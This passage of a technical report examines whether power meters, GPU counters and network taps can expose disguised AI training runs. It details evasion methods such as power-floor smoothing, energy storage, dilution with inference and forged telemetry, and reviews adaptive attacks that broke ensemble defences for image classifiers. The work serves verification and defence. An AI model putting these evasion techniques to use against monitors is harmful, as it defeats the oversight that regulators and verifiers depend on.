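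### A test on three small devices

Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, distinguished training from inference using network traffic alone. They used federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends only its updated weights to a server, which combines the weights from all the devices and returns the result. Their system had one server and two clients, each running on an NVIDIA Jetson board, a small computer for use outside data centres.

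The boards trained an image classifier and a small network that recognises human activities. For inference, they ran a model that finds objects in pictures. An observer recorded the timing, size and direction of packets without reading their contents. A classifier used features such as traffic volume, transfer speed and delay to distinguish learning from inference, and was right every time. When the boards were learning, it also identified which of four phases they were in with 95.9 per cent accuracy. In most of its errors, it confused sending the model to the clients with evaluating it.

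The perfect score provides little evidence about large clusters. The learning and inference tasks used different models and data, so the classifier may have learned to tell the applications apart. Oyaniyi and colleagues argue that the two kinds of traffic are naturally distinct and that the result does not depend on the laboratory set-up, but they tested only that set-up. It included no prefill-to-decode transfers, and no one tried to disguise the training.

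Researchers have measured training traffic on thousands of GPUs, but the claim that a network tap could distinguish it from large-scale inference still rests mostly on reasoning. Operators already keep flow records, so they could help test the claim inexpensively by running the same model on the same servers, first in training and then as a busy service, and comparing the records.

### The claim about traffic between GPUs

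The closest thing to a traffic result inside a single server comes from Rahman and Tajdari. Their classifier caught disguised training on several GPUs 99.6 to 100 per cent of the time in the held-out-strategy test. They tried four families of disguise, all based on data parallelism. The first imitated a service that keeps learning while it answers requests, and the second also combined gradients from several batches before each update. The third diluted training with inference, and the fourth also staggered the training to spread NVLink traffic over time.

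Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of their success to this traffic. They write that the classifier learned to recognise AllGather and ReduceScatter, two operations that GPUs perform over NVLink when each holds only part of a model's weights. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, which they mention only as an additional signal for a fuller monitor. The classifier must therefore have relied on side effects, such as changes in power, utilisation, memory activity or PCIe traffic.

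The operations do not quite match those expected in the disguised runs either. The classifier supposedly learned the pattern from runs that divided the weights among GPUs, whereas the disguised runs gave each GPU a full copy. Such runs normally combine gradients with a third operation, AllReduce, which has the same effect as ReduceScatter followed by AllGather, so the pattern could still appear in them. Rahman and Tajdari could have checked this by comparing the classifier's output with a direct NVLink reading or by removing the counters most likely to reflect the effect, but they report neither test.

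The results suggest that training is harder to disguise on several GPUs than on one. A classifier trained without examples of disguise detected 57 per cent of the training that imitated a learning service on one GPU, and all of it on several. For diluted training, the detection rate rose from 52–60 per cent on one GPU to 87–94 per cent on several. Staggering the traffic reduced the rate to 72 per cent, which would make sense if detection depended on when the GPUs exchanged data.

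The collection included 224 ordinary training runs on several GPUs. If it contained far fewer inference runs on several GPUs, the classifier may instead have learned that a server with many busy GPUs is usually training. That rule would fail in a data centre that serves large models.

A tap between servers would not have recorded any of these runs because each stayed within one machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across several machines to be distinctive too, but they did not test it. Their result is good evidence that on-chip telemetry can reveal training, but very little evidence that network traffic can.

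### Training that synchronises rarely

Developers are looking for ways to train with less communication so that they can use slower links or combine chips in distant buildings, not to evade detection. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is the best-known method. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange and combine their changes. Some later variants exchange one part of the model at a time, which replaces one large burst of traffic with several smaller ones.

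For example, a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters has about 140 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. A group that sends them once a second needs an average of 1,120 gigabits a second, but only about 11 if it sends the same amount every 100 seconds. In the second case, a tap between the groups would record rare, large transfers that might resemble an operator copying a model to new servers.

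The frequent bursts would continue inside each group. A tap between servers would still record them if the group covers several servers, but would miss them if the group fits in one, because they would then travel over NVLink. The power evidence may weaken as well. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of single workloads, without the other jobs that a facility would run, three detectors flagged 59, 47 and 100 per cent of the power traces from asynchronous training, in which the chips do not wait for one another.

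Rare synchronisation also makes learning less efficient. Between exchanges, the copies train on different data and drift apart, so combining them loses some of the progress each has made. The loss tends to grow with the number of groups and the time between exchanges. This loss affects how well the bandwidth cap proposed by Scher and Thiergart would work. Suppose 128 chips serve a million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, this takes 32 megabits a second, so a cap of 100 megabits a second would leave plenty of room. Sending 140 gigabytes through that cap to synchronise would take more than three hours, or about 11,000 one-second training steps. Compression would shorten the delay, but a run that synchronised so rarely might learn poorly. The effect would have to be measured on large models before a verifier could rely on the cap.

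The cap would also restrict honest operators. Sending the 23.5-gigabyte cache under it would take about half an hour, so prefill and decode would have to stay within the same group of chips. Services that handle video would probably need a higher limit, which would let gradients through more often.

Scher and Thiergart expect that large training runs would take place in a few large data centres if there were no restrictions, and that an agreement would push violators towards distributed training. Several sites with around 5,000 chips each could then carry out a large run together, so a verifier might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The traffic recorded by a network tap at one such site could look like ordinary training of a permitted size, and the verifier would have to compare sites to discover that they were training the same model.

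### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model attempts a task many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training then changes the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the infrastructure for one model changed between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the chips read prepared sequences of data. In the reinforcement-learning stage, training depended on long attempts, software tools and scoring of the results. Some GPUs trained the model while others ran inference, and the two sets could grow independently. The report gives no figure for the share of computing used for inference.

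None of these works measured network traffic, but the likely pattern can be inferred from the design. The chips that generate attempts would have the same traffic as an ordinary service, since they do the same work. Only the smaller training group would exchange gradients. The attempts are mostly text, so they would add little traffic. The most distinctive traffic would probably be the new weights, which the training group has to send to the inference machines repeatedly. An ordinary service needs new weights only when the operator adds machines or replaces the model.

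An operator could send new weights to the inference machines less often, but those machines would then generate attempts with an older version of the model. The training group can learn less from each attempt if its current model might no longer make it, so the run would slow. The gradient exchange within the training group would still not be hidden.

Reinforcement learning creates a problem for compute accounting even if every instrument works. Suppose a run uses 800 chips to generate attempts at tasks and 200 to train on them. A verifier that counts only chips with gradient traffic would record a fifth of the computing. It would correctly classify the other 800 chips as inference, even though they produce the data the run depends on. An agreement would have to state whether generating those attempts counts towards the training limit, and a verifier would need to know where the inference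 chips' outputs go.

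## Whether hiding one signal disturbs the others

An operator who disguises a training run has to change what the chips do, which may affect a measurement the operator had not considered. If this happened reliably, a network tap or a set of counters would reveal many of the runs that escaped a power meter. The evidence is one small test on a desktop computer and a larger body of engineering work on smoothing the power draw of AI data centres, which operators do to protect the electricity grid.

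### Side effects of a working disguise

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, studied a similar problem in malicious software. Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel without touching the others. Someone disguising a malicious program has to keep it working, so changing one feature that the classifier measures usually changes others as well. If x stands for the program's original features and δ for the change the attacker wants, the modified program has the features

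x + δ + η

where η is everything else that changed because the program still had to run. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. For example, to make a malicious Android app look harmless, they added components from harmless apps. Each component needed valid inputs and the code it depended on, and those additions could register as features too. The attacker does not choose the direction of these changes, so they can make the program look more suspicious or less.

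A training run fits this description well because the training schedule is the program, the readings from every instrument are the features, and the run still has to improve the model. To flatten the power trace, an operator has to alter the schedule or the equipment around it. Altering the schedule may also change network traffic, memory use and temperature.

Pierazzi and colleagues also require that the disguised program look ordinary to a person inspecting it, though *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that attackers need not meet this condition. The condition probably matters more in a data centre under inspection, where the readings have to match the workload the operator declared.

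In experiments with 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both the Android classifier and a hardened version of it, despite the side effects of the code they added. This took only a few minutes per app on average. They had copied the code from harmless apps, so its side effects probably looked mostly harmless too. Training hidden among genuine inference may be harder to detect for the same reason.

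One of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises may have left a new trace in the chip's own counters. Memory use normally rises early in a training run, and this disguise hid the rise by claiming the memory before training needed it. In response, Rahman and Tajdari added features that record how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off. The retrained classifier caught every disguise in its training data, but they do not report how much the new features contributed.

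### Extra power at the wall

Only one published measurement appears to show a disguise affecting a second channel. Rahman and Tajdari compared smart plug and NVML readings on a desktop computer across an idle baseline, 12 ordinary jobs and 36 disguised training runs. The rest of the machine, measured as wall power minus GPU power, used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. It used 180 to 230 watts under four families of disguise, because they made the CPU work hard. NVML did not capture this increase because it reports only on the GPU.

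The four families of disguise disrupted the timing of the work, imitated a service that keeps learning, diluted training with inference, or changed how many batches the run combined before each update. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor combining NVML with wall or rack power would detect evasion that NVML alone misses. Their data support this for some disguises, with several limits.

They tested 14 families of disguise on the desktop and name only these four as raising the CPU's power. The other ten include training at low GPU utilisation and the feedback controller, which were among the hardest disguises to catch from the counters. Two of the four were easy to catch from the counters, even for a classifier with no examples of disguise. The wall reading would therefore add most for the other two, the imitated learning service and dilution, which that classifier missed about half the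 time. The plug test did not include the white-box disguises, so it provides no evidence about diluted LoRA.

The extra CPU work may come from how the researchers wrote the disguises. Generating decoy requests or controlling the GPU from a script can keep a CPU busy, but a better programmer might move that work to the GPU or prepare it in advance. An operator with a large run to hide would have good reason to do this.

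The effect may also be harder to notice in a data centre. Eight 700-watt GPUs draw 5,600 watts when fully busy, so an extra 100 to 160 watts of CPU power is less than 3 per cent of that. The share would be larger if disguising each GPU took its own CPU time. CPU use also varies between ordinary servers. Rahman and Tajdari had no recordings of data processing or of inference for many simultaneous users, both of which could raise CPU power without any training.

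The study did not include a detector trained on the combined readings. The mismatch is a real side effect on one machine, but nobody knows how many disguised runs it would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

### Smoothing power for the grid

Some operators already hide the power signature of training for reasons unrelated to inspections. Their work is a natural experiment because they aim to change one signal and sometimes report what happened to the others.

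*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains why engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA want to remove the swings in power draw, which can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in a large training run. In the trace the paper analyses, most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to frequencies at which turbine shafts and long transmission lines can resonate. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data centre changes its load, how far the load can move within a short time, and how strongly it fluctuates at sensitive frequencies. These limits cover the range in which someone reading a facility meter would look for the rhythm of training.

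One remedy is filler computation, which keeps the GPUs busy with useless work while they exchange gradients. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that starts extra matrix multiplications when a GPU's activity drops. It could raise a GPU's power to its rated maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5 per cent. It also used a considerable number of CPU cores and much of the bandwidth between GPU and host computer, because it had to process readings from the GPU every millisecond.

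Here too, a program that reshaped the GPU's activity increased the load on the host. A meter on the whole server could detect the extra CPU power, and NVML's PCIe readings could show the extra traffic. Other designs may avoid much of this added load. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes filler computation that uses only data in the GPU's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, and no cache or main memory. This design was meant to avoid slowing the training, but it should also leave little trace in the memory counters. Side effects of poorly designed software are therefore weak protection against an operator with good engineers.

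The extra energy is harder to avoid. Suppose the gradient exchange takes up a share t of each step and the power is lower by a fraction s during it. Filling the gap completely raises energy use by

t × s / (1 − t × s)

Filling the drop in power while chips exchange data increases the energy used in each training step. If the exchange takes 30 per cent of the step and power falls by 30 per cent, the increase is about 10 per cent. If power falls by 80 per cent, it is about 32 per cent. A deeper drop is easier for a meter to detect and takes more energy to fill.

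Filler also makes the load less like inference by keeping average power near the maximum, whereas the load of an ordinary inference service rises and falls with demand. A verifier that used both the rhythm and the level of the power trace would lose evidence from the rhythm, which filler removes, but gain some from the level. An operator could lower the average by running the chips more slowly, but would then train less.

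NVIDIA built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The company lists programmable limits on how quickly power rises, a minimum power level, and a timer that delays the drop when work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real hardware with an artificial load. In their simulation using the power trace of a real training run, setting the minimum at 90 per cent of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5 per cent.

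The power floor reduces the cadence but does not remove it. The floor can be set no higher than 90 per cent of rated power, and short peaks can reach at least 110 per cent, so power can still vary by about 20 per cent of its rated level. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues raised the power drawn during the exchange, and their tracker still caught every window. They did not model the GB200's power-floor feature, so it is unknown how well a tracker would work against it.

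The GB200 also records wear on its smoothing feature, because heavy use shortens the feature's life. A verifier might infer from this record that a chip had been smoothing a strongly varying load, which would be odd for a chip declared to be serving users. The record would help only if the operator could not reset or falsify it.

Servers must still exchange gradients when filler or a power floor is used. The chips burn extra energy while the data cross the network, so a tap between servers should still record regular bursts even when the power trace is nearly flat. This is inferred from how the methods work, as Choukse and colleagues did not publish traffic measurements.

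### Energy storage

A battery or a bank of capacitors can hide the power swings without changing the work. It charges while the chips exchange gradients and supplies power while they calculate. Choukse and colleagues, who favour placing it in the rack, say that storage wastes no energy, but Kimpson and colleagues list the energy lost in each charge and discharge as a drawback. Storage does lose some energy, but far less than filler, which turns all the extra power into heat.

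Storage can smooth a rack's power draw without changing the chips' signal. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* cites a comparison by NVIDIA in which GB300 racks with storage shelves drew about 30 per cent less peak power from the grid, while the GPUs' power profile stayed the same. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a prototype rack power supply that turned a sudden 80 per cent drop in the rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. It needed no changes to the software, model or GPU firmware.

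If an operator defeats the facility meter without slowing training, a current probe, the on-chip counters and a network tap should record the same activity as before. This helps a verifier with several channels, but the disguise gives them no extra evidence, so the combined system is only as good as its remaining channels.

The verifier can recover the power evidence by moving the meter. To hold the facility's load level, the storage has to absorb or supply the difference at every moment:

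power from storage = power drawn by the chips − level load

Suppose a cluster draws 10 megawatts for 0.7 seconds while it calculates and 7 megawatts for 0.3 seconds while it exchanges gradients, for an average of 9.1 megawatts. Every second, storage that smooths the draw to this average supplies 0.9 megawatts in the busy phase and absorbs 2.1 megawatts in the quiet phase. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, a meter on the storage would record the training cadence in that flow, and so would a meter between the storage and the chips.

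How practical this is depends on where the storage sits. A single battery at the building's supply needs one more meter. If every rack has its own storage, as in the GB300 design, the verifier needs a meter in every rack. At 72 GPUs per rack, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 139 of these meters, which is many more than one for the facility but far fewer than a probe on every GPU.

In the example, the storage moves only about 0.18 kilowatt-hours in each half of the cycle, but it does so about 7.8 million times in a 90-day run. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that repeated charging and discharging can make batteries wear out faster, and that data centres also need their storage for backup power and grid services. Engineers therefore often pair batteries with supercapacitors, which can deliver high power briefly but store little energy.

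Smoothing power for the grid may also leave part of the training signal visible. The design in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) prioritizes fluctuations that strongly excite the grid, so others could get through. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes high-performance control of batteries for smoothing training loads as an open challenge. Large changes, such as the start or end of a run, need much more storage than a one-second cycle, and Choukse and colleagues propose handling them with the GPUs' own power controls instead. An operator trying to hide training could smooth its power more thoroughly than the grid needs, but this would cost more.

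Verifiers cannot treat a smoothed power trace as evidence of hidden training. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites proposals for grid connection requirements that would limit how strongly a data centre's load oscillates. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) concludes that adjusting the workload is only a supplement to other measures, which suggests that storage and power electronics will provide much of the smoothing. Facilities that train openly may therefore have flat power traces. A facility declared to run only inference has less reason to smooth a one-second power cycle, since its servers do not normally work in step, but it may share a building or an equipment design with a facility that trains.

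An operator can also smooth a site's total power draw without storage if several jobs share the site. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* proposes coordinating delays across workloads so that their fluctuations do not add up. The delays should not stop each job from exchanging its gradients, so a network tap that can separate the jobs should record the same bursts at different times. The method does not help much with one large run whose chips all have to wait for one another.

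### Checking for forged telemetry

A hardware operator who controls the software can report any counter values, so forging them leaves no side effects in the counters that would reveal the forgery. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change every feature by any amount can always find a disguise that works, provided some set of readings would pass as harmless. Forging the counters does not change what a sealed power meter records, so the counters and the meter can disagree.

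The desktop data give an idea of how much disagreement a verifier must tolerate. Rahman and Tajdari's formula predicts the wall power from the GPU's reported power, so the verifier can calculate

gap = wall power − (0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts)

For honest work, the gap is zero on average, but the typical error of a single reading is 38 watts. If the errors follow a bell curve, a limit of 88 watts flags 1 per cent of honest readings. An operator would have to under-report the GPU's power by about 156 watts for the limit to catch 95 per cent of the forged readings. At one reading a second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean 864 false alarms a day, so the verifier would have to average over longer periods.

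Averaging over a whole run should help considerably. The power used by the rest of the machine differed by only about a dozen watts between ordinary AI and scientific jobs, so a forgery of a few tens of watts might stand out. But the disguised runs that loaded the CPU also raised the gap by 100 to 160 watts without any forgery. A single wall meter cannot distinguish hidden GPU power from genuine CPU work, and a verifier who had to allow for heavy CPU use would need a much looser limit. A meter on the GPU's own supply would avoid this problem if it recorded steady power, which the probe Gargiulo and Kulp used did not.

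The formula would also need recalibrating for each type of machine. Power supplies lose some energy as heat, so one extra watt at the GPU should add slightly more than one watt at the wall. The fitted figure of 0.97 is lower, perhaps because the GPU's readings are noisy or because the CPU did less in the jobs that used the GPU most.

The tolerance also depends on how many chips share a meter. Suppose a GPU draws 350 watts while serving users and 700 watts while training, and the operator replays inference telemetry on every GPU that trains. If all 72 GPUs in a rack are training, the rack draws twice the power its counters report, and even a crude meter would detect the difference. At the building's supply, real GPU power would exceed reported power by 10 per cent if one GPU in ten was training and the rest were serving users, and by 1 per cent if one in a hundred was training. Changes in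 cooling and other equipment could hide a 1 per cent difference. An operator could also over-report power for some GPUs and under-report it for others so that the total matched. Rack meters make that harder, because the totals would have to match in every rack.

A verifier could compare how the two traces rose and fell, not only their averages, because the two instruments' readings in the desktop test were typically less than a tenth of a second apart. A replayed recording might match the average but not the fluctuations. Energy storage between the GPU and the meter would prevent this comparison, because the meter would no longer follow the chips from second to second. If a rack smooths changes in power over 30 seconds or more, the verifier has to compare averages over several minutes or put its meter on the chips' side of the storage.

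The check covers only the power reading. An operator who reported power truthfully but invented the other eight counters would pass it. The invented values would still have to fit the true power trace, but many false values could fit because the energy a chip uses per calculation varies widely. The signed readings that Rahman and Tajdari propose do not depend on a second instrument, and including a fresh number from the verifier would stop the operator from replaying old readings. A verifier could use both methods, since the meter would provide some protection if someone broke the signing.

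Similar checks could compare reported link traffic with measurements from a network tap, or reported idle time with power meter readings. No published study has tested how often such checks would detect a forgery or wrongly flag an honest operator.

### Disguises that weaken every channel

The disguises discussed so far mostly target one signal. Dilution and slower training, however, weaken the evidence in all channels at once, because they reduce the amount of training in each observation window.

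In Gargiulo and Kulp's diluted LoRA training, the optimizer update took up only about 1 per cent of each recording, so a detector that averaged memory use, power or traffic over a whole recording would struggle to notice it. The decoy work is genuine inference, so its readings and any side effects are those of permitted work, like the code that Pierazzi and colleagues copied from harmless apps. The main evidence against this is the extra CPU power in Rahman and Tajdari's diluted runs, which may only reflect how they generated the decoys.

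Dilution weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. Diluting full fine-tuning leaves longer gaps between gradient exchanges, but each exchange is as large as before, because its size depends on the model and not on how often it trains. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would still send about 140 gigabytes each time. A detector that looks for individual exchanges should therefore be less affected than one that measures average traffic. LoRA makes each exchange smaller. If the run updated 1 per cent as many weights, it would send about 1.4 gigabytes each time, much less than the 23.5-gigabyte cache that an inference service might send after reading a long prompt. In that case, a network tap would probably add little to the power evidence.

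Slowing the chips or leaving them idle between steps has a similar effect. Average power and utilisation fall towards those of a lightly used service, and exchanges come less often. But the same rule applies to the size of each exchange, and memory use should stay high as long as the model remains on the chip.

Varying the work in each step did best of the disguises against the simulated facility meter, but it probably disguises only one signal. It breaks up the rhythm that the power tracker follows, but the same chips still exchange gradients of the same size after every step. A network tap that recognised which chips communicate and how much data they send would not need a regular rhythm. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, a tap would remove much of the disguise's benefit, and the operator would still lose learning efficiency.

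Dilution reduces training throughput, but the published losses may overstate the effect for a large company. Gargiulo and Kulp counted only training tokens, so their figures treat inference used as cover entirely as a loss. A company with real customers could use their requests as cover and sell the results. Its training would still be slower, because a run that would take 100 days on the whole fleet would take 1,000 days on a tenth of it, even with no other losses. Finishing in 100 days would require a fleet ten times larger. Dilution is therefore most practical for a run that is small compared with the operator's legitimate business.

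Rahman and Tajdari's view that dilution is uneconomic for the largest runs seems plausible for a company racing to finish a new model. It is less convincing for a state that can wait, or for fine-tuning, which needs far less computing.

### Evasion families and channels

The table shows how each family affects the evidence in each channel. "Measured" means researchers recorded the effect on hardware or, where noted, in a simulation. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the method works, but nobody has recorded it. "Untested" means the evidence does not settle even the likely direction of the effect.

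No one has published a test of a disguise at a network tap, so the whole last column is inferred. For any one family, the measurements in different columns usually come from different machines and different versions of the disguise. Only the desktop test recorded two channels at once.

| What the evasion changes | Facility meter | Current near the chip | On-chip counters | Network tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
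| Fills the exchange with extra calculations | Smaller swing, higher energy use (measured) | Untested | More traffic between GPU and host (measured) | Bursts remain (inferred) |
| Sets a minimum power level | Smaller swing, 10.5% more energy (measured in simulation) | Untested | Higher power reading (inferred) | Bursts remain (inferred) |
| Stores energy between chips and meter | Slower or smaller swings (measured) | No change (measured) | No change (inferred) | No change (inferred) |
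| Varies the work in each step | Much weaker rhythm (measured in simulation) | Untested | Untested | Irregular bursts of the same size (inferred) |
| Slows the work or adds idle time | Weaker rhythm (measured in simulation) | Somewhat weaker evidence (measured) | Weaker evidence (measured) | Fewer bursts of the same size (inferred) |
| Breaks up the optimizer update | Little change (inferred) | Still easy to detect (measured) | Untested | Little change (inferred) |
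| Dilutes full fine-tuning with inference | Untested with inference as cover | Somewhat weaker evidence (measured) | Weaker evidence, but extra CPU power at the wall (measured) | Same bursts, further apart (inferred) |
| Dilutes LoRA with inference | Untested | Much weaker evidence (measured) | Much weaker evidence (measured) | Small, rare bursts (inferred) |
| Trains without keeping the chips in step | Weaker rhythm (measured in simulation) | Untested | Untested | Rarer or less regular exchanges (inferred) |
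| Forges the counters | Contradicts the counters if they under-report power (inferred) | No change (inferred) | Whatever the operator reports (inferred) | No change (inferred) |

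## Attacks on combined defences in machine learning

Doubt about combining signals comes mainly from experiments on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still recognise the object. To find the alteration, the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, changes all the pixels slightly to increase that error, and repeats. This calculation gives a gradient, as in training, but the attacker uses it to adjust the image instead of the weights.

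Some researchers look for the smallest alteration that fools the classifier and report its distortion, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. Others limit the alteration, often to 8 out of 255 for each pixel value, and report the classifier's robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack.

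*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt to the new version. Rahman and Tajdari's final classifier is untested by this standard, because they retrained it after the white-box round and reported no further attack on it.

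### Three combinations in 2017

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations, assuming an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and its defences.

- **Feature squeezing** gives the classifier three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. It flags the image if the answers differ too much. Its designers chose the two simplifications to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. It was 99.74 per cent accurate on a test set that included attacks by people who ignored the defence.
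- **Specialists** are 20 classifiers that each cover a subset of the ten digits, used with one generalist that covers all of them. Disagreement among the 21 makes an image suspicious.
- **Three separate detectors** came from different research groups. One compares altered and genuine images, another does the same with values from inside the classifier, and a third measures how unusual the values in the classifier's last hidden layer are. The combination flags an image if any detector does.

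He and colleagues attacked each combination as a single target. For the 21 classifiers, their search minimised

(distortion)² + c × (sum of the penalties from all the classifiers)

Each penalty is large while its classifier has not yet given the wrong label, and c sets the balance between keeping the alteration small and making the attack succeed. For the detectors, the researchers built one function that returned the highest of the three alarm scores and ran the ordinary attack on it. The table gives the average distortion needed. The digits are handwritten, and the photographs are small pictures of ten kinds of object.

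| Combination | Images | No defence | Each part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 (colours), 1.57 (smoothing) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 (colours), 0.21 (smoothing) | 0.60 |
| Generalist and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every image, and feature squeezing even gave the altered photographs a lower average suspicion score than the genuine ones. The three detectors raised the distortion needed by 60 per cent, to 0.18, but spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 pixel values, that changes each value by less than one brightness step. He and colleagues therefore concluded that combining weak defences isn't enough.

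The results on digits give some support to the view that combining defences helps. Compared with no defence, colour reduction added 2.48 to the distortion an attack needed and smoothing added 0.19, while the combination added 3.38, more than the sum of the two. On the photographs, the combination added less than colour reduction alone. These comparisons are rough because each figure relies on the smallest alterations that one search found in a sample of about 100 images.

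He and colleagues also tested how often an image made to fool one of the three separate detectors fooled the others.

| Images made to fool | Also fool the image detector | Also fool the inner-value detector | Also fool the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image detector | | 43% | 96% |
| The inner-value detector | 51% | | 92% |
| The last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | |

At these rates, the other two detectors would have caught at least 82 per cent of the images if the attacker had aimed only at the last-layer detector. But an attacker who aimed at all three needed only a little more distortion to evade them. Disguises designed to fool one instrument are easier for the others to catch than disguises designed to fool the whole set, so testing a combination only against disguises aimed at single instruments gives little evidence of how well it would catch one aimed at them all.

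### Ensembles designed to resist attack

Combining several networks into one classifier is called ensembling, and designers soon built ensembles whose members were meant to make different mistakes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences recently published at leading conferences, including three ensembles, and got past all 13. Nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences.

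In one ensemble, each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the pattern of answers identified the object, so a few wrong answers need not change the result. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 57 per cent, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to less than 5 per cent. They also reduced the accuracy of another ensemble, trained to make its members' predictions differ, from 48 per cent to zero. Its designers had tested it with an attack that stopped after ten steps, and taking larger steps was enough to lower its accuracy to 26 per cent.

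The remaining ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks and attacked the average, although fooling two of them would have been enough. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5 per cent. EMPIR's designers had measured 13.5 per cent under a limit that allowed alterations more than three times as large.

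The same thing happened to a more recent defence. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave one network each image at four resolutions and combined the predictions of several of its layers. They had found that when an attack made the network mistake a dog for a car, the inner layers mostly still recognised a dog, so an attacker would have to fool many layers consistently. They reported robust accuracy of about 72 per cent on the ten kinds of object and 48 per cent on a harder collection with 100.

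A first attack appeared to reduce this almost to zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had a bug. It worked in rounds and measured each round's alteration from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total alteration could reach 20 times the limit. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledged the error in a revised version of their report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). Their corrected attack reduced accuracy from 62 to 11 per cent on the easier collection and from 48 to 14 per cent on the harder one, using networks they had trained with the designers' code.

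Fort used a stronger network and measured more than 20 per cent accuracy on the harder dataset under a correctly limited attack, but called the figure preliminary. The defence therefore keeps some strength, though much less than originally claimed.

Researchers testing layered safeguards for language models have since generally found that attackers who adapt to the layers can often get past several of them.

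### Why the combinations fell

All the components received the same input, and the attacker controlled all of it. Feature squeezing made its colour-reduced and smoothed versions from the one image the attacker had altered. The 21 classifiers and the three detectors also received the altered image, so the attacker could adjust a single alteration until it got past every component.

The errors also transferred between the three detectors, at rates of up to 96 per cent, even though different groups had designed them. Networks that learn the same task from the same images tend to rely on similar features.

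Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, varied how many layers the 16 networks shared in the ensemble of yes-or-no questions. Under the strongest attack tested that limited the change to each pixel, accuracy was 1.4 per cent when groups of four networks shared most of their layers, 7.1 per cent with groups of two, and 26.4 per cent when the networks were completely separate.

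Using separate networks wasn't enough without different tasks. Sixteen networks that were all trained to name the object kept almost no accuracy under attack. Adding more networks didn't help either, since 32 separate networks with different tasks kept 25 per cent.

Finally, designers reported some robustness that their defences never had. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place, so attacks that follow the gradient fail and the defence looks robust. The rule that *Ensemble everything everywhere* used to combine the layers' predictions had this effect. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a simple average, searched for images that fooled the simplified version, and used them on the real one. This reduced accuracy on the easier collection from 54 to 33 per cent before they improved the attack in any other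 way.

They also tested the designers' attack on a network they had modified so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60 per cent of the time. A study of disguised training could similarly check that the researchers' search for disguises succeeds against a detector they know to be weak.

### Combinations that kept some strength

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images as well as ordinary ones, has survived later tests better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues write that all other kinds of practical defence have eventually been broken. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues applied adversarial training to ensembles and measured robust accuracy after a 500-step search.

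| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks with ordinary training | 2% |
| One network with adversarial training | 44% |
| One network of twice the size with adversarial training | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately on attacked images, then combined | 47% |
| Two networks trained together on images that attack the pair | 52% |

Most of the gain came from adversarial training. Combining two networks added 5 points over a single network of equal size, but only when the two were trained together. The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered images from 95 to 87 per cent.

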